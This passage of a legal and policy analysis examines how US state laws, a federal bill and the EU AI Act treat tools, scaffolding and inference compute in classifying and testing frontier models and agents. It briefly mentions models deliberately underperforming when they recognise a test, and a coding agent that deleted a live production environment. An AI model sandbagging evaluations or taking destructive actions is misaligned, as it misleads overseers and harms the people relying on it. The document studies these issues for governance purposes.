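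A more serious problem is that the definition is circular. The developer must report a change, with its risk assessment, if the change is a substantial modification. But a change is a substantial modification only if it requires a risk assessment, and the definition does not specify which changes do. If the developer's own framework decides this, a company whose framework requires no new assessment for new tools would never have to report them, and the definition would be little improvement on California's law.

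"Necessitates" could also refer to an outside standard, under which a change qualifies if a careful developer would want to assess it. This seems the better reading, since otherwise the definition would have very little effect. But in practice, the company may not know whether browser control adds a serious risk until it has done the assessment.

The sponsors apparently saw that the definition needed clarifying, because the bill would require a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to issue regulations within 180 days of enactment with criteria for when a modification is substantial. Those criteria could make the definition less circular by naming changes that always need an assessment, such as letting a model act on live websites without approval, or they could just as easily keep it circular by referring developers back to their own frameworks. The bill would still require a large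 developer's framework to describe how the company decides whether a model includes a substantial modification.

An earlier discussion draft by Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, only authorized the Secretary of Commerce to write such criteria, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. The July bill made the criteria compulsory and set a deadline. The earlier draft also allowed the director of the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to order extra audits after a substantial modification.

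The bill's internal-use duty closely follows California's and would require a summary every three months. The main difference is that the Under Secretary would have to agree to any other schedule, whereas in California the developer can specify one in writing.

The federal definition would probably replace the state triggers. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says that the bill would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on catastrophic-risk transparency, and that the clause is aimed at laws such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. If the federal regulations were weak, states would have little room to make up for them.

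### Leaving the decision to the developer

The argument for developer discretion is that developers hold much of the technical knowledge. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, describes SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own risk management for this reason. Government bodies then check the companies' claims. The arrangement is supposed to produce evidence for later laws without locking in rules too early.

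The experiments on scaffolding give this some support. A new scaffold sometimes added almost nothing, while a larger token budget sometimes added a great deal. A statute that required a report for every new tool would require one for a calculator but not for a larger token budget. Developers can tell which changes matter and can revise their tests as their products change. A company that ships new features every week could also fairly object to a rule requiring it to publish a risk assessment for each one.

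The company that would have to write the report also decides whether one is due, and it has a reason to keep its test vague. The commitments in a framework are legally binding, as METR (2026) explains, and under SB 53 a large developer that breaks one can be fined up to $1 million per violation. A promise to act when the risk profile has materially changed would cost the company less, because the Attorney General would find it much harder to enforce than a promise to publish a new report whenever added tools raise a cyber score by ten points.

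OpenAI's framework suggests that this worry is real. In one document, for a largely overlapping set of models, the company wrote a fairly specific rule about integrations for Europe but only listed occasions on which it may run evaluations for California. Its expertise was the same in both cases, while the legal requirements differed. This is a single company, but the comparison is unusually direct.

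SB 53's timetable could also let a company apply a narrower test before publishing it. The company could narrow its test on 1 October, begin selling its agents the next day without a report, and publish the new test and a justification at the end of the month. It is uncertain whether a court would accept this, but the 30-day rule does not require the company to publish first. The company would eventually have to defend the change in public, which is some deterrent.

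Outsiders would also struggle to notice that a required report was missing. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, and that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. A journalist could ask why there was no report for the October agents, which would be on public sale, but could not ask about the agents that staff were using in August.

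Illinois will require large developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028. METR describes these audits as procedural. The auditor checks whether a developer followed its framework and published the required reports, not whether its models are safe. An auditor could therefore catch a company that ignored its own test in October, but would have much less basis for objecting that the test was too lax.

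Letting developers decide how large a change must be is easier to defend than letting them decide which kinds of change count. The developer may be the only one who knows how much capability its browser tool adds. But whether adding a tool can ever count as a modification is a legal question, on which developers have no special expertise. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues list the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California is still making as it implements SB 53. The state could use that choice to ask every large developer whether adding tools to a model with unchanged weights can require a new report.

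## Can the EU AI Act classify a model by its tools and autonomy?

The European Commission can place a model in the EU AI Act's strictest category for general-purpose models even if the model's training compute is below the threshold, and the Act requires it to consider the model's autonomy and tools when it decides. No authority has this power under the California, New York or Illinois laws. The Commission does not appear to have used the power yet, and it would face a legal difficulty if it did, because the category applies to models, while tools usually belong to a system.

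The EU AI Act has a category for general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. Providers, the Act's term for those who put a model on the market under their own name, must assess and reduce the systemic risks of these models, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. For other general-purpose models, providers mainly need documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of the training data.

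### The Act separates models from systems

The EU AI Act defines models and systems separately, which leaves less room than California law does to argue that a model's tools are part of the model. Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can be built into a variety of downstream systems. Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" that infers from its input how to generate outputs. California's definition of a model is close to the EU's definition of a system. It makes a model a kind of "system", which gives a lawyer a weak argument that the model's tools are part of it.

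Recital 97 explains how AI models relate to AI systems. (Recitals are the numbered explanations at the front of an EU law, which courts use to interpret its articles.) As the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* quotes it, models are essential parts of AI systems but become systems only when somebody adds "further components", such as a user interface. In the example of the engineer's login fault, the weights are the model. Adding a chat window makes them a system, and so does adding the overnight agent's command line, loop and memory.

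Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model usually counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 operations to train and can generate language or turn text into images or video. A model that can only transcribe speech does not count, even if it took 10^24 operations to train. In exceptional cases, a model trained with less compute counts because it performs a wide range of tasks competently. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

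### The first route: high-impact capabilities

Article 51 provides two routes into the systemic-risk category. Under the first, a model qualifies if it has high-impact capabilities, which Article 3(64) defines as those that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". The Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The model with 8 × 10^25 operations that falls outside the state laws exceeds this threshold, so the EU would presume it to be in the category whether or not it has a browser.

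*Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* describes the compute threshold as sufficient but not necessary, so a model below it can still fall within the category. A model trained with 8 × 10^24 operations that matched the best models would meet the first condition without any decision by the Commission. But its provider might never tell anyone, because according to a footnote in the guidelines, only compute figures trigger the duty to notify the Commission until it adds other benchmarks through secondary legislation. If the Commission added benchmarks and specified that providers run them with tools and a realistic scaffold, the first condition would also take tools and scaffolding into account.

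The compute count includes more than running the training algorithm. Recital 111 covers activities meant to enhance a model's capabilities "prior to deployment", such as synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. As a general rule, the European Commission wants providers to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. If a provider generates 100 samples of training data and keeps the best 10, it counts the compute for all 100.

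In the EU, a provider that trains a model on another model's answers counts the compute used to produce those answers, unless they are publicly accessible. It does not count the compute used to train the other model. Providers can also leave out compute used for safety tests and failed experiments. The California text leaves open how to count compute for distillation.

The threshold applies to computation used for training, and the recital lists only activities before deployment. An agent's inference compute therefore doesn't count towards the threshold, although the general rule might seem to include it because it contributes to what the agent can do. The table applies the guidelines to a model trained with 8 × 10^24 operations.

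| What the provider adds | Operations that count | Presumed to be in the category? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 × 10^24 | No |
| Reinforcement learning with 3 × 10^24 operations | 1.1 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Fine-tuning on private synthetic data that took 3 × 10^24 operations to generate | Just over 1.1 × 10^25 | Yes |
| The same fine-tuning, with the data published | Just over 8 × 10^24 | No |
| A browser, a memory and 100 times the inference compute | 8 × 10^24 | No |

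The Commission leaves out published data because providers may be unable to tell it apart from other public data. That reason hardly applies to data that the provider generated and published itself, though it makes sense for data that somebody else generated. Providers may also estimate their compute to within 30%, so a provider could report 8 × 10^24 when the true figure is 1.04 × 10^25.

On tasks where the 0.7 rule of thumb holds at this scale, the agent in the last row is equivalent to a model trained with about 2 × 10^26 operations. That is twenty times the European threshold, but the compute presumption does not cover the agent.

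### Tools in the rebuttal

Tools already matter on the first route, where a provider whose model is above the threshold can try to leave the category by arguing that, exceptionally, the model is not among the most advanced. The European Commission strongly advises such a provider to supply any information that bears on capability, including "expected tool use, and expected context length". The provider has the burden of proof. It cannot rely on its safeguards, because the Commission considers that a model with safeguards still poses systemic risks, which the provider must keep assessing and reducing.

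Suppose the Commission accepts a provider's argument that its model, which it plans to sell as a plain chatbot, performs well below the leading models. A year later, the provider gives the model a browser and a command line. The acceptance obliges the provider to notify the Commission again if any of the facts behind the decision change substantially, and expected tool use could easily be one of those facts. The Commission could then reverse its decision, so in this narrow case new tools could put a model back in the category with no change to its weights.

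The standard of "the most advanced models" also rises as models improve, because the Commission does not treat it as a fixed level of capability. Maldonado recommends a definition of this kind for the United States in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, published by the think tank Center for Data Innovation. A moving standard addresses the concern that a model with little training compute might overtake the frontier. It is less suited to the danger from open-weight models, which can be several months behind the leading models and still complete a serious attack. If such a model was trained with fewer than 10^25 operations, the standard may never include it.

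### The second route: designation

The second route is a decision by the Commission, taken on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The Commission must conclude that a model has "capabilities or an impact equivalent" to those on the first route. Annex XIII lists what it has to take into account:

- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the data set;
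- the training compute, which the Commission can also infer from cost, time or energy use;
- the types of input and output;
- benchmarks and evaluations of the model's capabilities;
- the model's reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it;
- the number of registered end users.

Point (e), on benchmarks and evaluations, includes the model's ability to learn new tasks, its "level of autonomy and scalability" and "the tools it has access to". The corresponding recital, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, also names autonomy and tools and calls for an overall assessment of the criteria. The European Commission's guidance for companies, *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, goes further and states that autonomy or tool use "can be decisive" in a designation.

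The Commission could therefore designate the model behind the agent in the last row of the table. It could have evaluators test the model with its browser and memory, find that it performs as well as the leading models at attacking computer networks, and note that 15,000 European businesses use it. Its modest training compute would count against designation but would not rule it out, because the annex sets no minimum scores and gives the criteria no weights.

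Tool access alone would not be enough for designation. The Commission would have to show that the model was equivalent to models with high-impact capabilities, and a weak model is still weak when connected to fifty programs. The Act mentions tools within the criterion on benchmarks and evaluations, which suggests that they matter mainly as evidence of what the model can do. The criteria do not name inference compute, but it could still affect a designation through test results, since models complete longer cyber tasks with a larger token budget.

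The phrase "or an impact" might allow the Commission to designate a model that is less capable than the leading models but has spread widely. But the annex measures reach mostly by registered users. People can download an open-weight model and run it without registering, so user counts are likely to understate the reach of the models that are hardest to control after release.

Article 51 of the Act contains both the 10^25 threshold and a designation route, where training compute is one of seven criteria. Writers on AI governance are therefore mistaken when they say, as they often do, that the Act looks only at training compute. Ansari writes that the frontier regimes now in force "attach to training compute", and lists the Act as silent on inference. That is a fair description of the threshold, but it leaves out the designation route.

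The statement is closer to the truth as a description of practice. The Commission does not appear to have designated any model under Annex XIII, whether for its tools or on any other grounds. Its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), which announced the enforcement powers it gained on 2 August 2026, mentions no designation. The scientific panel, whose 60 experts can send the alerts, had only recently met for the first time.

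Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*, reported from an internal document that the Commission had also de-prioritised rules on the criteria for designating systemic-risk models. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the compute threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year and adds that de-prioritised items might still come in 2026. The Commission can still designate models in the meantime, because the existing annex already applies, but a provider trying to predict whether a new agent will be designated has little guidance beyond the annex's list of criteria.

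Designation also comes late. A provider that expects to cross the compute threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that it will, which can be before training ends. A provider whose model the Commission designates under Annex XIII has no extra duties until it learns of the decision, and it can ask for a reassessment six months later. If the danger comes from tools the provider added after release, people may have been using them for months before the duties begin.

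### Whose tools does a model have?

A model cannot open a browser without a separate program to execute its tool calls, and that program closely resembles one of the "further components" in recital 97. A provider could therefore challenge a designation by arguing that the Commission had examined a system and then classified the model inside it.

I doubt this would succeed.

If the EU AI Act did not allow a model to be classified by its tools, the words about tools in Annex XIII would have almost no effect, and courts usually avoid reading a law that way. The European Commission also writes of the tool use "of the model", which treats tool use as a property of the model. A provider contesting its classification would do better to argue about which tools count.

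The case for counting tools when classifying a model is clearest when the provider sells the agent itself. Under recital 97, when a provider builds its own model into its own system, the rules for models still apply, along with the rules for systems. It is fair to count the tools because the provider chose them and can test the model with them. The case is also fairly clear for a model that its provider has trained to use a browser but sells without one, because much of the ability is in the weights.

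Tools that a customer attaches are harder to classify by. Ord's objection to counting inference compute also applies here, since the same weights might be dangerous in one customer's system and harmless in another's. A designation covers the model wherever it runs, which avoids two classifications for one set of weights. But the provider would owe duties for every copy because of what one customer had built.

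The Act's wording supports two readings. The phrase "has access to" is in the present tense, which favours counting only tools that the model already has. But the definition of systemic risk includes "reasonably foreseeable negative effects", which favours also counting tools that the provider should expect customers to add. The wider reading seems better for models that developers buy for building agents, because a command line is among the first tools they will attach. The Commission's guidance does not address the question.

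Autonomy raises a similar problem. The engineer made the overnight agent far more autonomous by changing one setting, and the Commission cannot sensibly reclassify a model each time a customer does that. It makes more sense to read a model's "level of autonomy" as how much it can do without help when a customer permits it. METR's time horizons would be natural evidence of this, although they depend partly on the scaffold and the token budget.

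### One model from pre-training onwards

For models already in the category, the EU rules avoid much of the American dispute over modified versions. The European Commission considers that a model's lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run. Whatever the provider does afterwards to develop the model, before or after release, belongs to the same model. (Separate rules apply when another company modifies it.)

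Under the guidelines, the developer that released a chatbot in March and sold browser-controlling agents on the same weights in October has one model. The result is the same if connecting a browser does not count as developing the model, which the developer could argue because the Commission's examples are techniques such as distillation and merging weights. In that case, the model has not changed since March.

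The provider must assess and reduce systemic risk continuously throughout the model's lifecycle, which the Commission defines to include the model's use. A provider that still relied in October on an assessment of the chatbot would struggle to show that it had met this duty. The duty arguably covers the summer too, when only the developer's staff used the agents, because the model had been on the market since March. The Code of Practice, a voluntary set of detailed commitments, sets out what the assessment should involve.

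The broad view of the lifecycle has less effect on models below the threshold. Their providers must track training compute after release, so later reinforcement learning can take an existing model past 10^25 operations. Tools don't add to that total, so a model that gains a browser keeps its classification unless the Commission intervenes or the model comes to match the most advanced models.

### Does the Act already reach agents?

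The EU could have settled some of this in its 2026 reform of the Act, which entered into force on 27 July according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) does not change Article 51 or Annex XIII. A new annex lists "Agentic AI", but only as a code for describing which high-risk systems an inspection body is qualified to check.

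The reform changes who supervises agents. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules for general-purpose models, now also has exclusive authority over most systems built on such a model by the model's developer or another company in the same group. It can order a company to give it access to these systems and explain them. It may use what it learns only for the purposes of the AI Act, but designating a model seems to be one of them. The office could therefore learn from supervising an agent how autonomously the underlying model works, and use that evidence to classify the model.

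Analysts at The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, have argued that the Act already applies to agents. *Governing AI Agents Under the EU AI Act* (Staes-Polet, 2025) describes an agent as a general-purpose model with added scaffolding. One chapter of the Act covers the model, and another can cover the whole agent, depending on how risky its use is. The European Commission has since taken much the same position, saying that the existing definitions cover agents and that agents are not a separate legal category, though it calls its thinking on agents preliminary. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) adds that companies providing agents also have duties under EU laws on data protection, cybersecurity and product liability.

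Even those who argued that the Act covers agents were not satisfied with that coverage. *New Report Urges EU to Clarify Governance of AI Agents* (Werner, 2025) describes the June 2025 report *Ahead of the Curve* as a call for the EU to clarify how the Act applies to agents. By May 2026, two of The Future Society's own staff, Gardhouse and Oueslati, were more critical. Their Tech Policy Press article, *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents*, argues that the Act's drafters did not have agents in mind and that critical gaps remain.

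One of Gardhouse and Oueslati's examples is Kiro, an Amazon coding agent that deleted a live production environment in December 2025. Such an accident can be damaging, but a much less capable model could cause it, so putting more models in the systemic-risk category would be a poor remedy. Their point about interactions between agents is a stronger objection to the Act's method of classification. Some risks emerge only when agents work together, even though no single output is harmful. They object that the Code of Practice acknowledges such risks without explaining how to reduce them or whether model providers are responsible for them.

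A company could combine four small models from four providers, using one to plan, one to write code, one to search for weaknesses and one to check the results. The combined system might match a leading model at breaking into networks even though each model alone is far less capable. The Commission can designate a model, but it might find that none of the four has equivalent capabilities. If it designated the planning model anyway, the duties would fall on that model's provider, which may never have seen the software connecting the four.

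## Must models be tested with the tools and scaffolding they will be given?

A law that covers a model because of its training compute can still address tools and scaffolding added later if it requires the developer to test for the capabilities these will add. The results depend heavily on elicitation, the testers' effort to bring out the most a model can do using tools, scaffolding and inference compute. A developer that tests a model in a chat window and then sells it with command-line access has not tested the product it sells. The EU's Code of Practice sets a fairly demanding standard for elicitation, while California's law leaves the method to the developer.

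### Testing the enhanced model and leaving a margin

Heim and Koessler thought testers should measure the enhanced model, because that is what people will use, even though they wanted regulators to leave enhancements out of the compute count. They said a thorough evaluation should apply fine-tuning and other enhancements to bring out the model's full capabilities. They did not think developers needed to retest every minor variant, but suggested new tests periodically and whenever enhanced versions amount to a new model family.

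Even a thorough test can only include enhancements that already exist. The safety buffer that Heim and Koessler suggested adding to the compute threshold can also be applied to a test score to account for later enhancements.

Suppose a developer's framework requires stronger safeguards once a model can complete 50% of a set of network-attack tasks. The scores below are invented, but the gain from extra tokens is based on AISI's example, in which each doubling of the token budget added a little over five points.

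| Test setup | Score | Points below the 50% line |
|---|---|---|
| Chat window, no tools | 8% | 42 |
| Command line and simple loop, 10 million tokens | 30% | 20 |
| Same loop, 80 million tokens | 46% | 4 |
| Better scaffold, 80 million tokens | 51% | Over the line |

A developer that stopped testing at the second row would report a comfortable gap. But if it expects users to have eight times the token budget within a year, and a scaffold that adds another five points, it needs a margin of 21 points, so it should introduce the safeguards at 29%, a score this model has already passed. A developer that had tested the model only in a chat window would need a margin of 43 points and would have to guess at nearly all of it.

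The developer can also measure most of the 21 points instead of guessing, by running the test with 80 million tokens. AISI's runs at 50 million cost only about $10 each on average. The five points for a scaffold that nobody has written yet are hard to defend, because changing the scaffold has made anything from no measurable difference to a difference of more than 20 points. The sum also assumes that the two gains add up, which Davidson and colleagues could not establish.

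### What the EU code requires of a test

The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio et al., 2025) applies to models with systemic risk, not to AI systems. Under the chapter, providers should still consider the software around a model and the computing resources available at inference, as far as they can reasonably foresee them. The glossary treats versions with access to different tools as versions of the same model. The distinction between models and systems therefore causes much less trouble in testing than in classification under the Act.

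Appendix 3.2 of the chapter requires elicitation that is at least state of the art. Testers must minimise the risk of underestimating the model, including the risk that the model deliberately underperforms because it recognises a test. The appendix lists ways to do this, such as adapting inference compute, rate limits, scaffolding and tools, or fine-tuning the model. It then sets two minimum requirements:

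- Testers must match the elicitation abilities of the people who might misuse the model in the risk scenario concerned.
- They must match the model's expected use, for example with equivalent scaffolding or tool access.

Expected use includes integrations that the provider plans or is considering. It also includes known integrations of similar models, if the provider cannot rule out a similar use of its own model. The developer that released a chatbot in March and sold browser-controlling agents on the same weights in October therefore had to include a browser in its March tests if its engineers were already considering browser control. Even if they were not, the company would have known that customers run similar models in loops with a command line. The Act leaves open whether tools that customers attach count when the Commission classifies a model, but the code largely settles that foreseeable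 tools count for testing.

The requirement to match misusers is harder to apply because the chapter does not specify how skilled or well funded they are. It does give figures for some of the attackers that a provider's security measures may have to withstand, namely a group comparable to ten experienced professionals spending several months and up to €1 million on one operation. If testers assumed that misusers had the same €1 million budget, a tenth of it would pay for roughly 10,000 attempts at AISI's average cost.

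Testers can allow for this without making 10,000 attempts. They can measure how often single attempts succeed and calculate the chance of success over many. But if the rate is 2%, five attempts have about a 90% chance of all failing, which would look the same as a model that can never do the task.

The code therefore also covers the testers' resources. Testers need enough compute for long runs, parallel runs and repeats, and enough engineering support to find the software bugs and refusals that artificially reduce scores. They should have access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The chapter describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations.

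Providers must also give independent outside evaluators adequate resources. They can do without such evaluators only if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed, or if they have searched properly and found nobody qualified. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report that outside evaluators often get limited access, information and time, and object that the code calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means in practice.

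The chapter's version of the safety buffer is a margin that a provider must include when deciding whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must account for capability improvements after the assessment, under-elicitation in the tests, and possible safeguard failures. The chapter gives no figure for it. The provider must explain the margin in its model report to the AI Office, along with the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting the risk would no longer hold. In the example above, one such condition might be a public scaffold that raises the attack score by ten points.

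### When the provider must test again

Under Measure 7.6, a provider must update its model report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its justification for accepting the risks. The examples include:

- a material change in the model's capabilities through further post-training, "access to additional tools, or increase in inference compute";
- a material change in how people use the model or integrate it into AI systems;
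- a serious incident or near miss involving the model or a similar one;
- better evaluation methods, or other developments suggesting that the earlier assessment was materially inaccurate.

These examples explicitly name additions that California's phrase "substantially modified" may or may not cover. A provider can still argue that a particular browser tool makes no material difference, but it cannot rely solely on the weights being unchanged.

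The timing is also stricter for deliberate changes by the provider. If adding browser control requires an update, the company in the example must finish a full risk assessment and the updated report before it sells the agents in October. Internal use can also require an update, because the chapter's definition of use includes use by the provider itself. If the agents that staff started running in July undermined the March justification, the company would have to make an update within a reasonable time, even if it planned no sale.

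Providers must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months. They can skip an update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and affordances have not changed. The chapter lists access to tools among a model's affordances, so a provider that has added a browser would find it hard to use this exception. Between full assessments, providers run lighter tests at points they define, such as after a set time or increase in inference compute.

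Much still depends on the provider's judgment of what is material, but the provider has to explain that judgment to the regulator. The regulator receives the report, a description of how the testers elicited the model's capabilities, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. It could notice from the samples, for instance, that an agent kept running out of tokens halfway through a task.

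### Is the code binding?

The code is voluntary. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed it as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance with the Act. However, adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance, according to the code. A provider that does not sign must still evaluate its models and reduce their systemic risks under Article 55 of the Act, and must show by other means that it does so.

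The Commission lists 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that Meta declined to sign and that signatories could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. Moonshot and DeepSeek, two leading developers of open-weight models, are not on the list.

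The AI Office can now use its enforcement powers to demand information, obtain access to models for evaluation and require corrective measures, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Of these powers, access to models could matter most for elicitation, because the office could run a model in a stronger scaffold than its provider used and compare the scores.

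The AI Office's public steps so far have mostly been requests for information, and none of the steps described here settles how much elicitation is enough. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office sent the first formal requests on 24 August, with additional questions on Article 55 for providers of systemic-risk models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, describes requests prompted by incidents that summer. These requests covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor people's use of their models. The office had found the documents OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered insufficient. It has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing, and the European Commission's *Call for participants* invites experts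 to a workshop on embedded evaluations of systemic-risk models.

The chapter's reference to the state of the art will make such a ruling difficult. It lets the standard rise as testing methods improve, without amendments to the code, but a provider cannot look up which token budget or scaffold would satisfy it. The chapter's chairs and vice-chairs anticipated this kind of difficulty. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they urged the Commission to review the text regularly, for example every two years, and asked the AI Office to give continuing guidance on how to comply.

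### What developers disclose about their tests

System cards are the main public evidence of how developers test. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared eight developers' disclosures with Appendix 3.2, covering models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The practices it records include flexible token limits in cyber evaluations and pass@5 results in some evaluations of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

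Pass@5 counts a task as solved if at least one of five attempts succeeds. A model that succeeds on 30% of independent attempts at a task has an 83% chance of passing it under this measure. Readers need to know the number of attempts, the scaffold and the token budget to compare two scores, because each can change the result.

Some independent tests from 2026 give fuller disclosure. McFadyen and colleagues at AISI reported the scaffold, number of attempts and token budgets behind their scores, and METR reported its scaffolds and budgets. These details show that a larger budget helped a good deal on AISI's expert questions but made almost no difference to Opus 4.5 in METR's test of Claude Code. A system card that gave only a score would not show this difference.

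Developers also have more reason to elicit a model's full performance on general benchmarks than on tests of dangerous capabilities. High benchmark scores help sell a model, and Moonshot ran Kimi K3 at maximum effort on the general benchmarks it used to present the model. A high score on a test of dangerous capabilities brings the developer extra safeguards and delay. This does not show that any company has held back on such tests, but it is a good reason for a regulator to set a minimum standard for elicitation.

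### Would US law set one?

California does not specify the tools, number of attempts or token budget that developers must use when testing models. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a large developer only has to describe and follow its own method of assessing dangerous capabilities. A developer could meet this part of the law by testing a model with a single attempt in a chat window, if that is what its framework provides for.

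Two other provisions might limit this. The framework must describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards and industry-consensus best practices. A developer that wrote the EU code's elicitation rules into its framework would have to follow them in California too. The act also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A company that presented the 8% from the chat window as the limit of its model's ability, knowing that its own agents scored 30%, would be taking a legal risk. But the prohibition exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, and it does not require anyone to run the better test.

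Illinois's annual audits, which check compliance, would not supply the missing standard either. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that the auditor needs technical expertise in frontier model safety. That expertise would help the auditor spot a developer that promised to test its model with a browser and did not, but if the developer's framework never promised that test, there would be no commitment to enforce.

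The FRONTIER Act, the bill before Congress, sets no standard for testing models with tools and scaffolding, but it could lead to one. The House text requires the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to set minimum requirements for developers' frameworks within 180 days of enactment. Those requirements must cover how a developer assesses dangerous capabilities, and the Under Secretary could use them to require testing with realistic tools and scaffolding. The bill's list of framework contents does not mention elicitation.

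The bill's rules for independent verification organisations may offer a stronger basis for requiring such tests. These licensed outside bodies would assess the largest developers at least every six months. An applicant for a licence would have to submit its benchmarks and methods and explain how they will keep pace with changes in frontier models. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence if advances in technology made the methods obsolete, so a verifier that still relied on chat-window tests after the industry had moved to agents could lose its licence. The assessments would apply only to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years.

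| Rules | Who chooses the test method? | Must the tests include expected tools? |
|---|---|---|
| EU code | The provider, above a minimum standard | Yes |
| California SB 53 | The developer | No |
| Illinois audits | The developer; the auditor checks compliance | No |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | The developer, under federal rules not yet written | Only if the regulations require it |

### Scaffolds that do not exist yet

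A test in March 2026 cannot include a scaffold that someone writes in March 2027. The EU code deals with this through the safety margin and monitoring after release. Providers must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable versions of the model on the market, unless the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has been assessed. The chapter also suggests watching software repositories and public forums, where a new scaffold might well appear first.

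Monitoring works best when the new scaffold is public and the provider runs the model on its own computers. The provider can then test the model with the scaffold, restrict access or withdraw the model. But it may never learn of a scaffold that an attacker keeps private, and it has to update the report only if it has grounds to believe that something has changed.

The provider of an open-weight model may be unable to do much about a new scaffold even if it learns of it, because it cannot recall the copies people have downloaded. The margin it chose before release must therefore last as long as people use those copies. In the earlier example, the model tested 20 points below the line. If the token budget an attacker can afford doubled every year and the gains continued at AISI's rate, extra tokens alone would use up those 20 points in less than four years.

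## Who answers when another company builds the agent?

The company that writes a scaffold often did not train the model. Frontier AI laws mainly place duties on the company that did, so whoever chooses an agent's tools and permissions may have few duties under them. The table covers three agents whose builders have not trained their own models. The first builder uses an API, a programming interface that lets its software send requests to a model on the model developer's computers.

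| Agent | Who has duties under the US state laws? | Who has duties under the EU AI Act? |
|---|---|---|
| A start-up's coding agent, built on a frontier model through an API | The model's developer | The model's provider, and the start-up as provider of a system |
| A company's agent, built on an open-weight model trained with 8 × 10^24 operations | Nobody | The model's provider (few duties), and the company as provider of a system |
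| A criminal group's agent for breaking into networks | The model's developer, if it is a frontier model | The model's provider, and in theory the group |

### In the US, duties follow the training

Under the text of SB 53 that AGORA reproduces, only those who train frontier models are frontier developers. The start-up has not trained one, so it does not have to produce a framework, transparency report or incident report, even if its agent runs unattended for a week. Davis Wright Tremaine read the New York act as also covering only those who train frontier models, and not companies that license or host other developers' models.

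The model's developer must publish its transparency report by the time it gives the start-up API access, because deploying a model includes making it available for combination with other software, such as the start-up's scaffold. Access given mainly to develop or evaluate the model is exempt. This exception would cover a start-up that tests an unreleased model for the developer, but not one that already sells a product built on it.

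The developer does not have to issue a new report when the start-up later connects a browser, because the developer is still supplying the same model. The start-up might be offering a substantially modified version, but only frontier developers have to report on those.

The developer's risk assessments should still account for agents like this one. Catastrophic risk includes a foreseeable and material risk that deploying a model will materially contribute to very large harm, and a developer that sells API access knows that customers will connect its model to command lines. The developer also has to report a qualifying incident that involves its model, whoever built the agent. But California's 15-day deadline runs from when the developer discovers the incident, and it may not discover it, because API requests contain what the model read and wrote but may not show what happened afterwards on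 a customer's machines. The start-up has no duty to tell anyone, though California lets members of the public report incidents.

California's definition of a frontier developer seems to leave a gap when two companies share the training. Suppose one company publishes the weights of a model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations, and another adds 3 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning to make it work better in an agent. The count includes the original training run, so the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the result is arguably a frontier model. But a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, enough computing power to pass the 10^26 threshold. The second company has used only 3 × 10^25 operations, and the first never trained anything above the threshold, so California may have a frontier model with no frontier developer. A court could credit the second company with the first one's computing,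 but the words "the person has used" make that difficult.

### Harm caused "in combination with other software"

The definition of catastrophic risk excludes harm that a frontier model causes in combination with other software if the model "did not materially contribute to the harm". This seems at first to free the developer of responsibility whenever another company built the agent.

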